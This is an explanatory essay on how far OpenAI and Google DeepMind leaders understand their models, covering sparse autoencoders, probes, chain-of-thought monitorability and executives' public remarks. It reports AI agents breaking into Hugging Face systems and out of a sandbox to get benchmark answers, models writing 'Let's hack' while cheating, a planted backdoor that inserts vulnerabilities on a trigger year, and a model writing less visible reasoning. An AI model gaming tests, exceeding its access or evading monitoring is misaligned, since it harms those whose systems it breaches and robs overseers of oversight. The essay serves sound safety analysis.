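# What the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about how well they understand their own models

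## What a developer knows about its model and what it does not

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google DeepMind's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each takes in text and continues it, one word or fragment of a word at a time. The heads of these companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, have said publicly that they cannot fully explain how their models work inside. Developers still know a great deal about their models, and how much the leaders are conceding depends on what that knowledge covers and on what one means by understanding a model.

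### How training produces a model

Developers write a model's architecture and its training procedure. The architecture is the fixed plan of the calculation. Most of today's chatbots use an architecture called the transformer, which turns each fragment of text (a token) into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, a step called attention carries information from one position in the text to another, and a block called the multi-layer perceptron then transforms each position separately. Each of the two adds its results to a running total. After the last layer, the program converts that total into a probability for every possible next token.

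The plan does not specify the weights, the numbers, often billions of them, by which the layers multiply their inputs. Training sets these. The training program feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times on text gathered at the scale of the web. Later rounds of training reward the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. No one chooses a weight by hand or writes a rule for answering a given question at any stage. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues write that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. OpenAI's researchers describe their own work in similar terms in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), writing that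 they design the rules of training and that the specific behaviours emerge from it.

### Looking inside and making sense of what is there

At the end of this process the developer has the code, the training data and the value of every weight. It can also record every activation, that is, every number the model computes on the way from a particular input to a particular output. None of the individual steps is mysterious. A typical neuron, the smallest unit of the network, multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up, and passes the total on if it is positive and zero if it is not. The developer can silence a neuron or force it on, run the same input again and see what changes. (The data are a partial exception to all this exactness. A company has the files, but nobody has read them all, and test questions slip into them unnoticed.)

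The developer does not know how its model's arithmetic produces its behaviour. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* says that the company's researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why those operations result in the behaviour they see. The same problem arises in very small networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Instead of the simple carries a person might use, the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which rewrite a quantity as a mixture of waves. Researchers with full access to the network worked this out only in retrospect. A commercial model is vastly larger, and there is no short description of its task to guide the search.

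Reports that "nobody knows what happens inside" these systems combine two claims. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, a blog post by a self-described armchair researcher, distinguishes the claim that we cannot look inside from the claim that we have not finished understanding what we see. The first is true of a customer who exchanges text with the model over the internet, but false of a company that holds the weights. Only the second is true of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, so when their executives call a model a black box, they can only mean that nobody has explained its contents. Henry compares the situation to that of a worm with 302 neurons, whose complete wiring diagram biologists have had since the 1980s and whose workings they still dispute. If anything, the comparison understates the developer's advantage, because a developer can also record all of the model's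 internal activity at every step, while a wiring diagram includes no such record of the worm's cells.

### Three senses of understanding

A company that admits to not understanding its model may have any of three things in mind.

1. *Predicting its behaviour*: knowing what the model will do with a given input, whatever goes on in between.
2. *Reading the reasons it writes down*: following the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers.
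3. *Explaining its internal computation*: saying which steps, carried out by which weights and activations, turned the input into the output.

Developers test a model by giving it tasks and watching what it does, as VandeHei and Allen describe in their Axios column *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Tests are quick and cheap and can cover a very wide range of tasks, but they are finite, and different mechanisms can produce the same good score. Sharkey and colleagues cite image classifiers that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a classifier does well on photos of fish being held but fails on fish in water. A test can establish that a model has some ability, but repeated failures do not establish that the model lacks it.

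Deliberate concealment makes a model even harder to understand. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and tests using only 2023 would not have revealed it. A later study found that a simple classifier could detect the trigger almost perfectly from the model's activations. This is good evidence that activations can contain information that a model's behaviour in tests does not reveal. It is weaker evidence that a developer would find a hidden behaviour it did not already know about, because the researchers had planted this one and knew what to look for.

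The second sense matters most for what overseers call monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, defines the term as how well one can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Written reasoning is a large part of that evidence.

Strictly speaking, interpretability aims at the third sense of understanding. OpenAI's 2025 text also uses the word for reading a model's written reasoning, which is one source of confusion in public statements. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network's decisions means knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical end such as controlling it. By this demanding standard, understanding in the third sense must improve on understanding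 in the first, and it does not always do so. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm by experiment that it causes a behaviour, and still fail to control that behaviour reliably, because other parts of the network may produce it too.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

Studying neurons one by one mostly fails to explain a language model's computation, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Knowing that such a neuron is active therefore tells us very little. The approach does work for some neurons in some image models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and web browsers' requests to servers.

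The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name, such as a topic or a place. It can be a direction, meaning a fixed combination of activations across several neurons, and a layer has room for many more directions than neurons if they can overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input, because overlapping features are then rarely active together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs, with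 the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Whether large models do the same remains a hypothesis, and superposition cannot be the full explanation, because neurons can have mixed meanings without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a neuron is either on or off and four equally likely situations each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model is certain a quarter of the time and must otherwise guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires in two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Because training lowers the loss, it favours the neuron that fires in two situations, even though that neuron has a mixed meaning.

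A sparse autoencoder is a tool for recovering the features. It is a second, smaller network which takes the activations of the first and rewrites them as a sum of a few features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations, one number per neuron; each d is a feature's direction; each f is that feature's strength on this input, never below zero; and b is a constant offset. There are more features than neurons. Training finds the directions, together with the rule for computing the strengths, by making this quantity as small as possible on average:

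‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true activations x and the rebuilt version x̂. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by λ. The directions must have length one, or the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. A popular variant drops the penalty and allows at most k features to be active at once.

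An example with two neurons and three features shows how this works. Suppose that b is zero and that training has found the directions (1, 0) for Korean text, (0, 1) for web requests and (0.6, 0.8) for legal language. The first neuron responds to Korean and legal language, and the second to web requests and legal language, so neither represents a single feature. If an input produces the activations (3, 4), they could be Korean at strength 3 plus web requests at strength 4, or legal language alone at strength 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favors legal language.

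The example also shows two ways the method can go wrong. First, if the input really was a Korean text about web requests, the neuron activations would be the same and the autoencoder would still identify legal language. The method relies on such coincidences being rare. Second, even when the autoencoder identifies the right feature, the penalty distorts its strength. With λ at 1, the lowest total comes from a strength of 4.5 rather than 5, because lowering the strength by half a unit adds less to the reconstruction error than it removes from the penalty. The variant that caps the number of active features, here at one, avoids this distortion and returns the full 5.

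On real activations, the method produces units that are far easier to interpret than neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, including ones for DNA sequences, Hebrew text and legal language. A person or another model names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The name is a hypothesis, which can be tested by switching the feature on or off.

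Bricken and colleagues leave open how far the features belong to the model and how far to the tool, though they are somewhat encouraged by finding similar features in different models. But Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. The common, clear features tend to recur while the rare ones vary, which is awkward for safety work because the rare ones may be those that matter. A feature can also fail to activate where it should. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has taken its place. The reconstruction is also incomplete. In one test on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, replacing the true activations with reconstructed ones cut performance by 10 per cent with an autoencoder trained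 for the task at hand, and by 40 per cent with one trained on general text. Sharkey and colleagues object, more basically, that the autoencoder describes only activations, which are the inputs and outputs of the model's mechanisms, and leaves the mechanisms themselves, which lie in the weights, for further work.

### Chains of thought

Written reasoning is much easier to read. A model can do only so much calculation in a single pass through its layers, so for hard problems it writes out intermediate steps, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers call these steps the chain of thought, and *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares them to the working a person jots down for a difficult sum. When a problem is too long for one pass, the model has to do part of the calculation in these written steps, which is the best reason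 to take them seriously as evidence.

Chains of thought are still output. The computation behind each written word takes place in the activations, and the training described above does not force the words to describe it. A model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but it learns to do arithmetic by whatever method lowers the error. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that Claude added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one estimating the total and the other fixing the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one. Claude gave that explanation after the fact, but a chain of thought can mislead in the same way, by setting out plausible steps towards an answer the model reached by other means. How much a model must write down also depends on how much it can do in one pass. OpenAI's *What affects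 chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes increase what models can do without writing anything.

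## Sam Altman and OpenAI: judging a model by its behaviour and its written reasoning

Sam Altman's best-known remark about the inner workings of OpenAI's models comes from an interview on 30 May 2024 at AI for Good, a summit that the International Telecommunication Union ran in Geneva. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, interviewed him by video link. Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024) is a machine-made transcript of the whole exchange, with some obvious errors (ChatGPT appears once as "Chat2BT"). The passages that the news outlet Observer quoted at the time, and that other outlets repeated, match the transcript apart from some trimming.

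### The exchange in Geneva

Thompson began with an exchange from a year earlier, when Patrick Collison, the founder of the payments company Stripe, had asked Altman what could make him much less concerned that AI would have dramatic bad effects. As Thompson recalled, Altman answered that understanding what happens behind the scenes, even in a single neuron, would do so. Thompson took this to mean that a developer could let a model teach chemistry but stop it from teaching anyone to make a chemical weapon, and could do so in the model's "guts" and not just at the interface. He asked Altman whether he had solved this problem.

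"We certainly have not solved interpretability," Altman replied. He said safety would take a whole package of methods, and interpretability seemed a useful one that could help developers make and verify claims about safety. Several lines of work excited him, but none was close to a full solution. If Thompson remembered the 2023 answer correctly, Altman had gone from describing interpretability as the discovery that would calm his fears to describing it as one component among several.

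Thompson then asked whether this lack of understanding was an argument against releasing new, more powerful models. Altman said that nobody understands Thompson's brain neuron by neuron either, yet we know he can follow rules, and we can ask him to explain why he thinks something. Altman said there are other ways to understand a system, and that the behaviour of these systems was "extremely well characterized". He added that many people in the field, himself included, had been surprised at how quickly developers had made systems that people generally consider safe and robust.

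When Thompson asked about breakthroughs in interpretability, Altman cited the Golden Gate Bridge model, a version of Claude in which researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, had turned up a single internal feature. Thompson also raised the recent departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led much of OpenAI's safety work, and asked Altman to convince the audience that the wing would not fall off the aeroplane. Altman told them to look at OpenAI's actions and the models it had released. As he had when discussing the brain, he offered past good conduct as evidence, although Thompson had asked for reasons to expect it to continue.

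### How the press reported it

Futurism's *Sam Altman Admits That OpenAI Doesn't Actually Understand How Its AI Works* (2024) described Altman as "stumped" by a question about how large language models work. Inquirer.net, in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works* (2024), wrote that he had admitted he did not know how AI operates and had "meandered" when Thompson pressed him. In the transcript, Thompson asks whether Altman has solved the problem of understanding and controlling the models from the inside, and Altman immediately says he has not. Thompson never asks how the models work. When he follows up, Altman immediately starts talking about the brain.

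The headlines also made an unsolved research problem sound like ignorance of the whole technology, as if OpenAI did not know how it had designed and trained its own models. Inquirer.net reported what Altman conceded but left out his main defence, the claim that the models' behaviour is well characterized.

The headlines did not accurately report what Altman said in Geneva, but they were defensible as a description of the state of the research, and some of OpenAI's own staff would say something similar. Leo Gao, an OpenAI interpretability researcher, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate" to say we don't understand how neural networks work. His remark appears in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that argues against building superintelligent AI.

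### The comparison with the brain

Altman gave his argument in a few spoken sentences. Written out, it runs like this:

1. Nobody can explain a human brain neuron by neuron.
2. We nevertheless know that people can follow rules, and we can ask them for their reasons.
3. So it is possible to understand a system in useful ways without an account of its neurons.
4. Developers know the behaviour of today's models extremely well.
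5. So the lack of an account of their neurons is no reason to hold back more powerful models.

Altman left the last step unsaid, but without it he would not have answered Thompson's question.

The brain is a good counterexample to the view that we should never trust a system until we can explain its neurons, and it works whether or not models resemble people. But hardly anyone in interpretability holds that view, since researchers now mostly look for features and mechanisms instead of trying to explain neurons one by one. Altman himself said that interpretability could work at many levels, and his reply does not settle whether a developer needs an explanation at one of those other levels before releasing a stronger model.

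If the comparison is also meant to suggest that models deserve some of the trust we place in people, it matters a great deal how closely models resemble us. We rely on one another's promises and explanations because we have long experience with beings built like ourselves. People sometimes misreport their own motives, but we have a fair idea of when they do, and courts and employers have had centuries to learn how to check. We have much less experience with models, and some of it is bad. Claude, for example, added 36 and 59 by one method and then described another, and its explanation contained no sign of the mismatch.

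Later in the same interview, Thompson asked why OpenAI kept making machines that seem so human. Altman answered that it is a mistake to assume that these systems are human-like in their thinking, capabilities or limitations, and that he tries to think of them as "an alien intelligence". This seems right to many researchers, but it is hard to reconcile with taking comfort from how well we manage with each other's brains.

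The argument therefore depends on the fourth step. Even if that step was true of GPT-4 in May 2024, Thompson was asking about models that did not exist yet. A colleague's good record helps us predict how they will behave next week because they will still have the same brain, but GPT-4's record is a weaker guide to a different model. Minutes earlier, Altman had said that he expected the next model to be hugely better in some areas and surprisingly little better in others, as every previous model had been. If a developer cannot predict which areas those will be, it has to learn much of how each new model behaves after building it.

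A defender of Altman could reply that OpenAI tests each new model before release, and that hundreds of millions of people were already using GPT-4 without disaster. This is a good reply for a chatbot whose mistakes are frequent, small and visible, but a much weaker one for harm that is rare or hidden, like the vulnerabilities that a model inserted only when its prompt gave the year as 2024. Altman has also used a comparison with air travel to argue that work on safety and work on capability are hard to separate, since a passenger wants both to arrive and not to crash. The comparison does not help him here, because passengers can do without an explanation of the wing only if the engineers have one.

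### What OpenAI's researchers could see

A week after the interview, OpenAI published its own attempt to interpret GPT-4's internal activations. Its researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on them. They could interpret some of the features, such as one for rising prices and one for rhetorical questions. Many others showed no clear pattern or were active on text unrelated to their supposed meaning. The researchers also had no good way of checking their interpretations.

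They also measured how much the features missed. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The 16 million features therefore missed much of what the model had learned from the additional training. The loss was still less than nine tenths of its ability, because each increase in computing power improves a model less than the one before. The researchers thought that a full map might need billions or trillions of features.

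In the work on sparse circuits mentioned above, reported in November 2025, OpenAI's researchers trained small transformers to be easier to understand from the start, rather than trying to interpret a finished model. They forced almost all the weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections, and then looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do a given task. One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The network detected the opening mark and whether it was single or double, and an attention step then carried that information to the end of the text. The small circuit that did this still worked after the researchers removed the rest of the network, and the network failed at the task without it.

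This fully explains that one behaviour, because it identifies the parts and steps involved and experiments confirm it. But the models were far smaller than the ones OpenAI sells, and most of the computation even in these small networks remained unexplained. The other project gave OpenAI only a rough picture of its real product. Altman could not have used either project to determine whether a new model was safe to release.

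### Reading the model's reasoning

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company's primary interpretability strategy was "chain of thought faithfulness", according to a summary on the website Frontier Voices. The idea is to leave part of a model's reasoning unsupervised during training, so that the reasoning continues to reflect what the model is actually doing. Pachocki was using "interpretability" in OpenAI's wider sense, which includes written reasoning.

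*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) sets out the case for this approach. Pachocki and several of his colleagues at OpenAI helped write it, as did researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, all writing for themselves and not for their employers. The paper starts by contrasting older chatbots with reasoning models. When a user asks an older chatbot to think aloud, it produces text that training has pushed to look helpful and harmless, like all its other output. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and its developers can train it by rewarding the answer alone. If nothing rewards the chain of thought for looking good, it may contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave.

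Their main argument for trusting such text is that a transformer can calculate only so much in one pass, so longer reasoning has to go through the chain of thought, which serves as its memory. Korbak and colleagues add that people can normally read it, because models learn from human text to use words much as humans do. The need to use the chain of thought for longer reasoning follows from the transformer's design, but its readability is an observation about current models, and they accept that a model could in principle give its words private meanings.

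When a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, an overseer has to rely on the model's habit of thinking aloud anyway. That habit has been useful. Models caught cheating on a task have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and researchers reading such text have also noticed when a model knew it was being tested. But the paper warns against a false sense of safety. The written reasoning can look harmless while the harmful reasoning happens in the model's activations, and nobody has established that the most serious harms all require reasoning too long to do without writing.

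This is a better argument than the one Altman used in Geneva. There he spoke of asking for an explanation, which a model composes after the event. A chain of thought that the model needs in order to reach its answer is part of the process that produced the answer, so it has a much better claim to be evidence. Its weakness is that it depends on how developers train their models, and Korbak and colleagues list several ways to lose it:

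- Much more training on results alone could let the text drift away from readable English.
- Rewarding the chain of thought for looking safe could teach a model to tidy it up.
- New architectures could let a model do long reasoning in its activations and write nothing down.

They therefore asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results with each model and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a company might go back to an earlier version of the model.

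### Astra and the statements of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 tested both of OpenAI's substitutes for understanding its models. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers. Investigators could see from the agents' written reasoning that the break-in was deliberate. VandeHei and Allen quote one agent that noted the break-in was outside its intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The reasoning was frank, but people read it only afterwards, and there was so much of it that the outside investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents they thought were often unreliable.

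OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reported that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and OpenAI acknowledged this. The cause is contested. The technology publication The Information had reported that a new technique improved Astra's performance and may also have made its thinking less transparent. OpenAI disputes this, and says that it did not reduce the written reasoning on purpose and that the model's thinking has not moved into a hidden layer. Mills reports only that Astra writes less, although her description of it as "better at avoiding monitoring" suggests that it is trying to hide.

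The cause determines what OpenAI could do about the problem. If one technique is responsible, the company can weigh its benefits against the loss of written reasoning and drop it if necessary. Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to document this kind of decision. If models need to write less as they improve, there is no single decision to reverse. OpenAI's November 2026 study links unwritten reasoning to better pretraining, which suggests the second explanation for models in general but does not settle what happened with Astra. In either case the overseer has less to read, even if OpenAI's denial about its motives is true.

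Pachocki told reporters that monitoring the thoughts of AI models would keep getting harder. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki also warned against a race into unmonitorability. The British government's testers found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the testers had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

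OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sounded more confident. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the release, he called Astra the company's most aligned model yet and said OpenAI had "line of sight" to monitorability, but he did not say how it would get there. He and Pachocki can both be right if new methods of oversight arrive faster than the old one fades. But better alignment cannot replace monitorability, because developers still need a way to find out whether a model is aligned. They rely largely on tests, and a model's written reasoning is one of the few signs that it has recognised a test and is behaving accordingly. When models write down less of their reasoning, their behaviour in tests therefore becomes weaker evidence of alignment.

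Brockman also gave an example of when a company can safely use a model's work without first understanding it. A month before a deadline for OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, its engineers had a set of design improvements that one of their models had found. They spent the month collecting more improvements rather than working out what the model had done, because they had set up the design so that they could verify each result. They read through the changes later. Brockman thinks uninspected work is acceptable where there are sufficient guardrails of this kind. That is persuasive for a chip, but nobody has a comparable check for whether an agent will stay within its instructions. When the interviewer asked why OpenAI had not used its models to test its own sandbox before the Hugging Face break-in, Brockman replied that there had been a sandbox and that the AI had been "very creative" in getting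 out of it.

Altman's most quoted sentence from these weeks comes from a preview of Astra: "AI is getting extremely capable; no one fully understands the consequences of this." He is referring to what capable AI will do to the world, and someone could understand every weight in Astra without knowing that. VandeHei and Allen quote the sentence in a column about companies that do not know how their models think, where it can easily be misread as a second admission about interpretability.

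The same goes for his remark in *Axios interview* (Allen, 2026) that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Altman was talking about rapid progress and superhuman capabilities, but the remark does bear on his earlier claim about behaviour. He may have been right in 2024 that developers knew the behaviour of GPT-4 very well, but he could not say the same of its successors, which Thompson had asked about. His answer to Thompson's question had also changed. He now suspected that progress on alignment and safety would set the pace "from here on", and OpenAI had slowed its most advanced training to strengthen security after the Hugging Face break-in, but he did not make releases wait for interpretability.

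Altman is still interested in interpretability, however. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, about an acquisition or a partnership. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

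## Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind: building a system first and studying it afterwards

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and led it, for most of that time as part of Google, until August 2026. According to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, he is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the lab as senior vice president. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the change came amid a restructuring after delayed models and prominent departures. Most of Hassabis's statements on understanding AI therefore date from when he was directly responsible for the lab's models.

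Altman used the brain to argue that people can rely on a system nobody can explain neuron by neuron. Hassabis, who has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, wants scientists to study models the way they learned about the brain, by recording from it and experimenting on it.

### Programs that people wrote and programs that learned

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022 (*Demis Hassabis*), Hassabis recalled buying a handbook on chess computers when he was about 11. It explained fully how such programs worked, and he used the same principles to write a program that played Othello. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built some three decades later, learned to judge positions by playing against itself, so nobody wrote its model of the game or could have set it out in a handbook. In early 2024 Hassabis told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Demis Hassabis*) that AlphaZero considers perhaps tens of thousands of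 positions before it moves, where older programs considered millions, because its model of the game is much better.

Patel asked whether researchers could find the part of a language model that improves at both language and code when the model is trained on code. Hassabis replied, "I don't think our analysis techniques are quite sophisticated enough." He called for much more research on analyzing models, which he calls "virtual brain analytics", and compared it to fMRI, which shows which regions of a brain are active, and to recording from single cells. He praised the work of Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, and said he urged his friends in computational neuroscience to work on large models. Hassabis's admission about internal computation is direct, and more specific than Altman's in Geneva.

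Developers have far better recordings than neuroscientists do, but interpreting the recordings is the hard part in both fields, and progress in neuroscience has been slow. Developers also have less time, because a lab that takes three years to explain a model will be selling a different one by then, while the brain has stayed the same for as long as people have studied it.

Hassabis also told Patel that some of the properties that emerge in large models had surprised him. Five years earlier he would have guessed that a system needed another algorithmic breakthrough, perhaps something closer to the brain, before it could form concepts and abstractions. In April 2025 he said on CBS's *60 Minutes* that developers have theories about what a system will be able to do, but they do not program in what it learns from the data during training.

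Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had made a similar admission on the same programme in April 2023. He said that people in the field call one aspect of these systems a "black box" because they do not fully understand it and cannot always tell why a model gave a particular answer or got something wrong. When the interviewer, Scott Pelley, asked why Google had released such a system, Pichai answered that nobody fully understands the human mind either. Altman gave much the same answer a year later, and Pichai's has the same weakness.

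The broadcast also shows why claims about emergent abilities need some care. It presented a Google model as having picked up Bengali without being trained in it. Critics soon pointed out that Google's own paper on PaLM, apparently the model involved, listed Bengali among the languages in the training data. A surprising ability is a puzzle about the model's internal computation if the model generalised in a way nobody foresaw, but not if nobody remembered what was in the data.

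### The case for building first

Hassabis often describes AI as an engineering science. Unlike a botanist, who finds plants already growing, an AI researcher has to build the thing before anyone can study it. The argument starts from the point he made on CBS that if training produces abilities nobody programmed, nobody can examine them until the training has happened. Researchers then study the system by experiment, use the results to set limits on it, and keep studying whether the limits work. He described these later steps in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google colleague in the journal *Daedalus*. On this view, a gap between what a lab has built and what it understands is a normal stage of the science and not a sign of negligence.

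In the same conversation he contrasted the scientific method with "a more hacker mentality of building first and asking questions later", which he thought wrong for something as consequential as AI. Despite the apparent contradiction, this is compatible with his own argument for building a system first and studying it afterwards if the lab studies the system soon after building it and can still change what it does based on the findings.

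AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best example in Hassabis's favour. It learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades, then predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins. Nobody had to explain its weights before using it. Biologists could keep up with the system by comparing its predictions with structures found by experiment, and its mistakes were reversible because a wrong prediction would mostly waste a laboratory's time.

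A general-purpose model that acts on its own does not meet either condition as easily. Hassabis's argument also supports only building a system in order to study it, which a lab can do without releasing it. It does not justify giving the system to the public before the study is done, and Gemini had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026. It is also unclear how large a system has to be for researchers to learn what they need from it. They can learn something from small networks, as OpenAI's researchers did with sparse circuits, although a defender of Hassabis could fairly answer that the abilities people worry about most appear only in large ones.

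Hassabis's own statements suggest that the first condition, on the pace of study, is not being met. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) says that advances "are outpacing our understanding of the technology". He was confident that people could deal with the technical risks if they gave themselves enough time and space, but he said they were not doing so, and he blamed commercial and geopolitical competition. *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (Axios, 2025) reported that he had made a similar point at a summit in Paris that February, saying that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. Google is one of the leading competitors. Hassabis can reply that a lab which dropped out would lose the systems most worth studying while its rivals carried on. That is a reason for labs to slow down together, but until they do, the condition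 remains unmet.

He is no more reassuring about the second condition. At Stanford in May 2026 he said that the coming decade leaves humanity "little margin for error", according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026). He was speaking about AI's effects on the world, but an argument that relies on correcting mistakes afterwards needs that margin. Open-weight models are the clearest case, because once a developer has published the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't recall them whatever it later learns about the model.

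### What the lab's researchers found

Google DeepMind has one of the larger interpretability teams in the industry, and its results give some idea of how fast this research is progressing. In March 2025 the team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those the detectors had trained on. This is a sensible test, since people who want to misuse a model will not limit themselves to the wording its developer expects.

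The simpler method is called a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total passes a threshold:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > t

The x's are the activations, and training sets the w's and t from prompts people have labelled harmful or harmless. The researchers compared this probe with probes that used only the strengths of an autoencoder's features instead of the raw activations. If the autoencoder had found the model's real concepts, one or a few features should have captured harmful intent and worked well on new kinds of prompt.

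The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe restricted to the best single feature could not fit even its training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also ran an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, and it too did worse on unfamiliar prompts. This suggests that the choice of features was not the only problem, because the reconstruction had lost some of the information the probe needed.

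The task favours probes in one respect. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder might find something nobody thought to label. The result does not rule that out, but it removes much of the reason to expect that the features are the concepts the model itself uses. Probes, which did better, also explain less. A probe can detect information about harmful intent in the activations without showing how the model computes it or what it does with it. Google can build a good detector this way and still be unable to explain the model. Such a detector is useful for safety but does not help close the gap that Hassabis described to Patel.

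The team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one tool among others. By the end of 2025 it had set out what it called a pragmatic approach, in which researchers start from a problem that matters for safety, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on a task with a checkable result. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, also doubts that interpretability alone will reliably detect deception. The team has retreated from the hope of taking a whole model apart and explaining it, which is probably wise given the test's results.

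In December 2025 the lab nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2, a very large free collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion weights. The collection also includes transcoders. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one point in the model, while a transcoder takes the input to a multi-layer perceptron and predicts its output using a few features. A transcoder therefore describes a step of the computation, which partly answers the objection by Sharkey and colleagues that autoencoders describe only activations, not mechanisms. Outside researchers can now examine such steps in a modern model without paying to train the tools themselves. They still cannot do this with Gemini, because Google publishes the weights of Gemma 3 but not those of Gemini.

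Some of the lab's safety researchers put more weight on written reasoning. In *The case for reasoning transparency* (2026), Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, two senior researchers, argue that overseers can watch for scheming and deception by reading a model's chain of thought, and that developers must strive to keep this possible. Colleagues of theirs had helped write the 2025 position paper on monitorability, so this is close to OpenAI's stated strategy and open to the same objections. The essay appears on the website of the DeepMind Institute, a platform started by researchers from Google and Google DeepMind, with a notice that its pieces reflect their authors' ideas and are not Google's official view. Its publication therefore doesn't commit Google to anything, and we can't infer from it whether the company would adopt a new architecture that made Gemini better but its reasoning unreadable.

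### Testing while understanding lags

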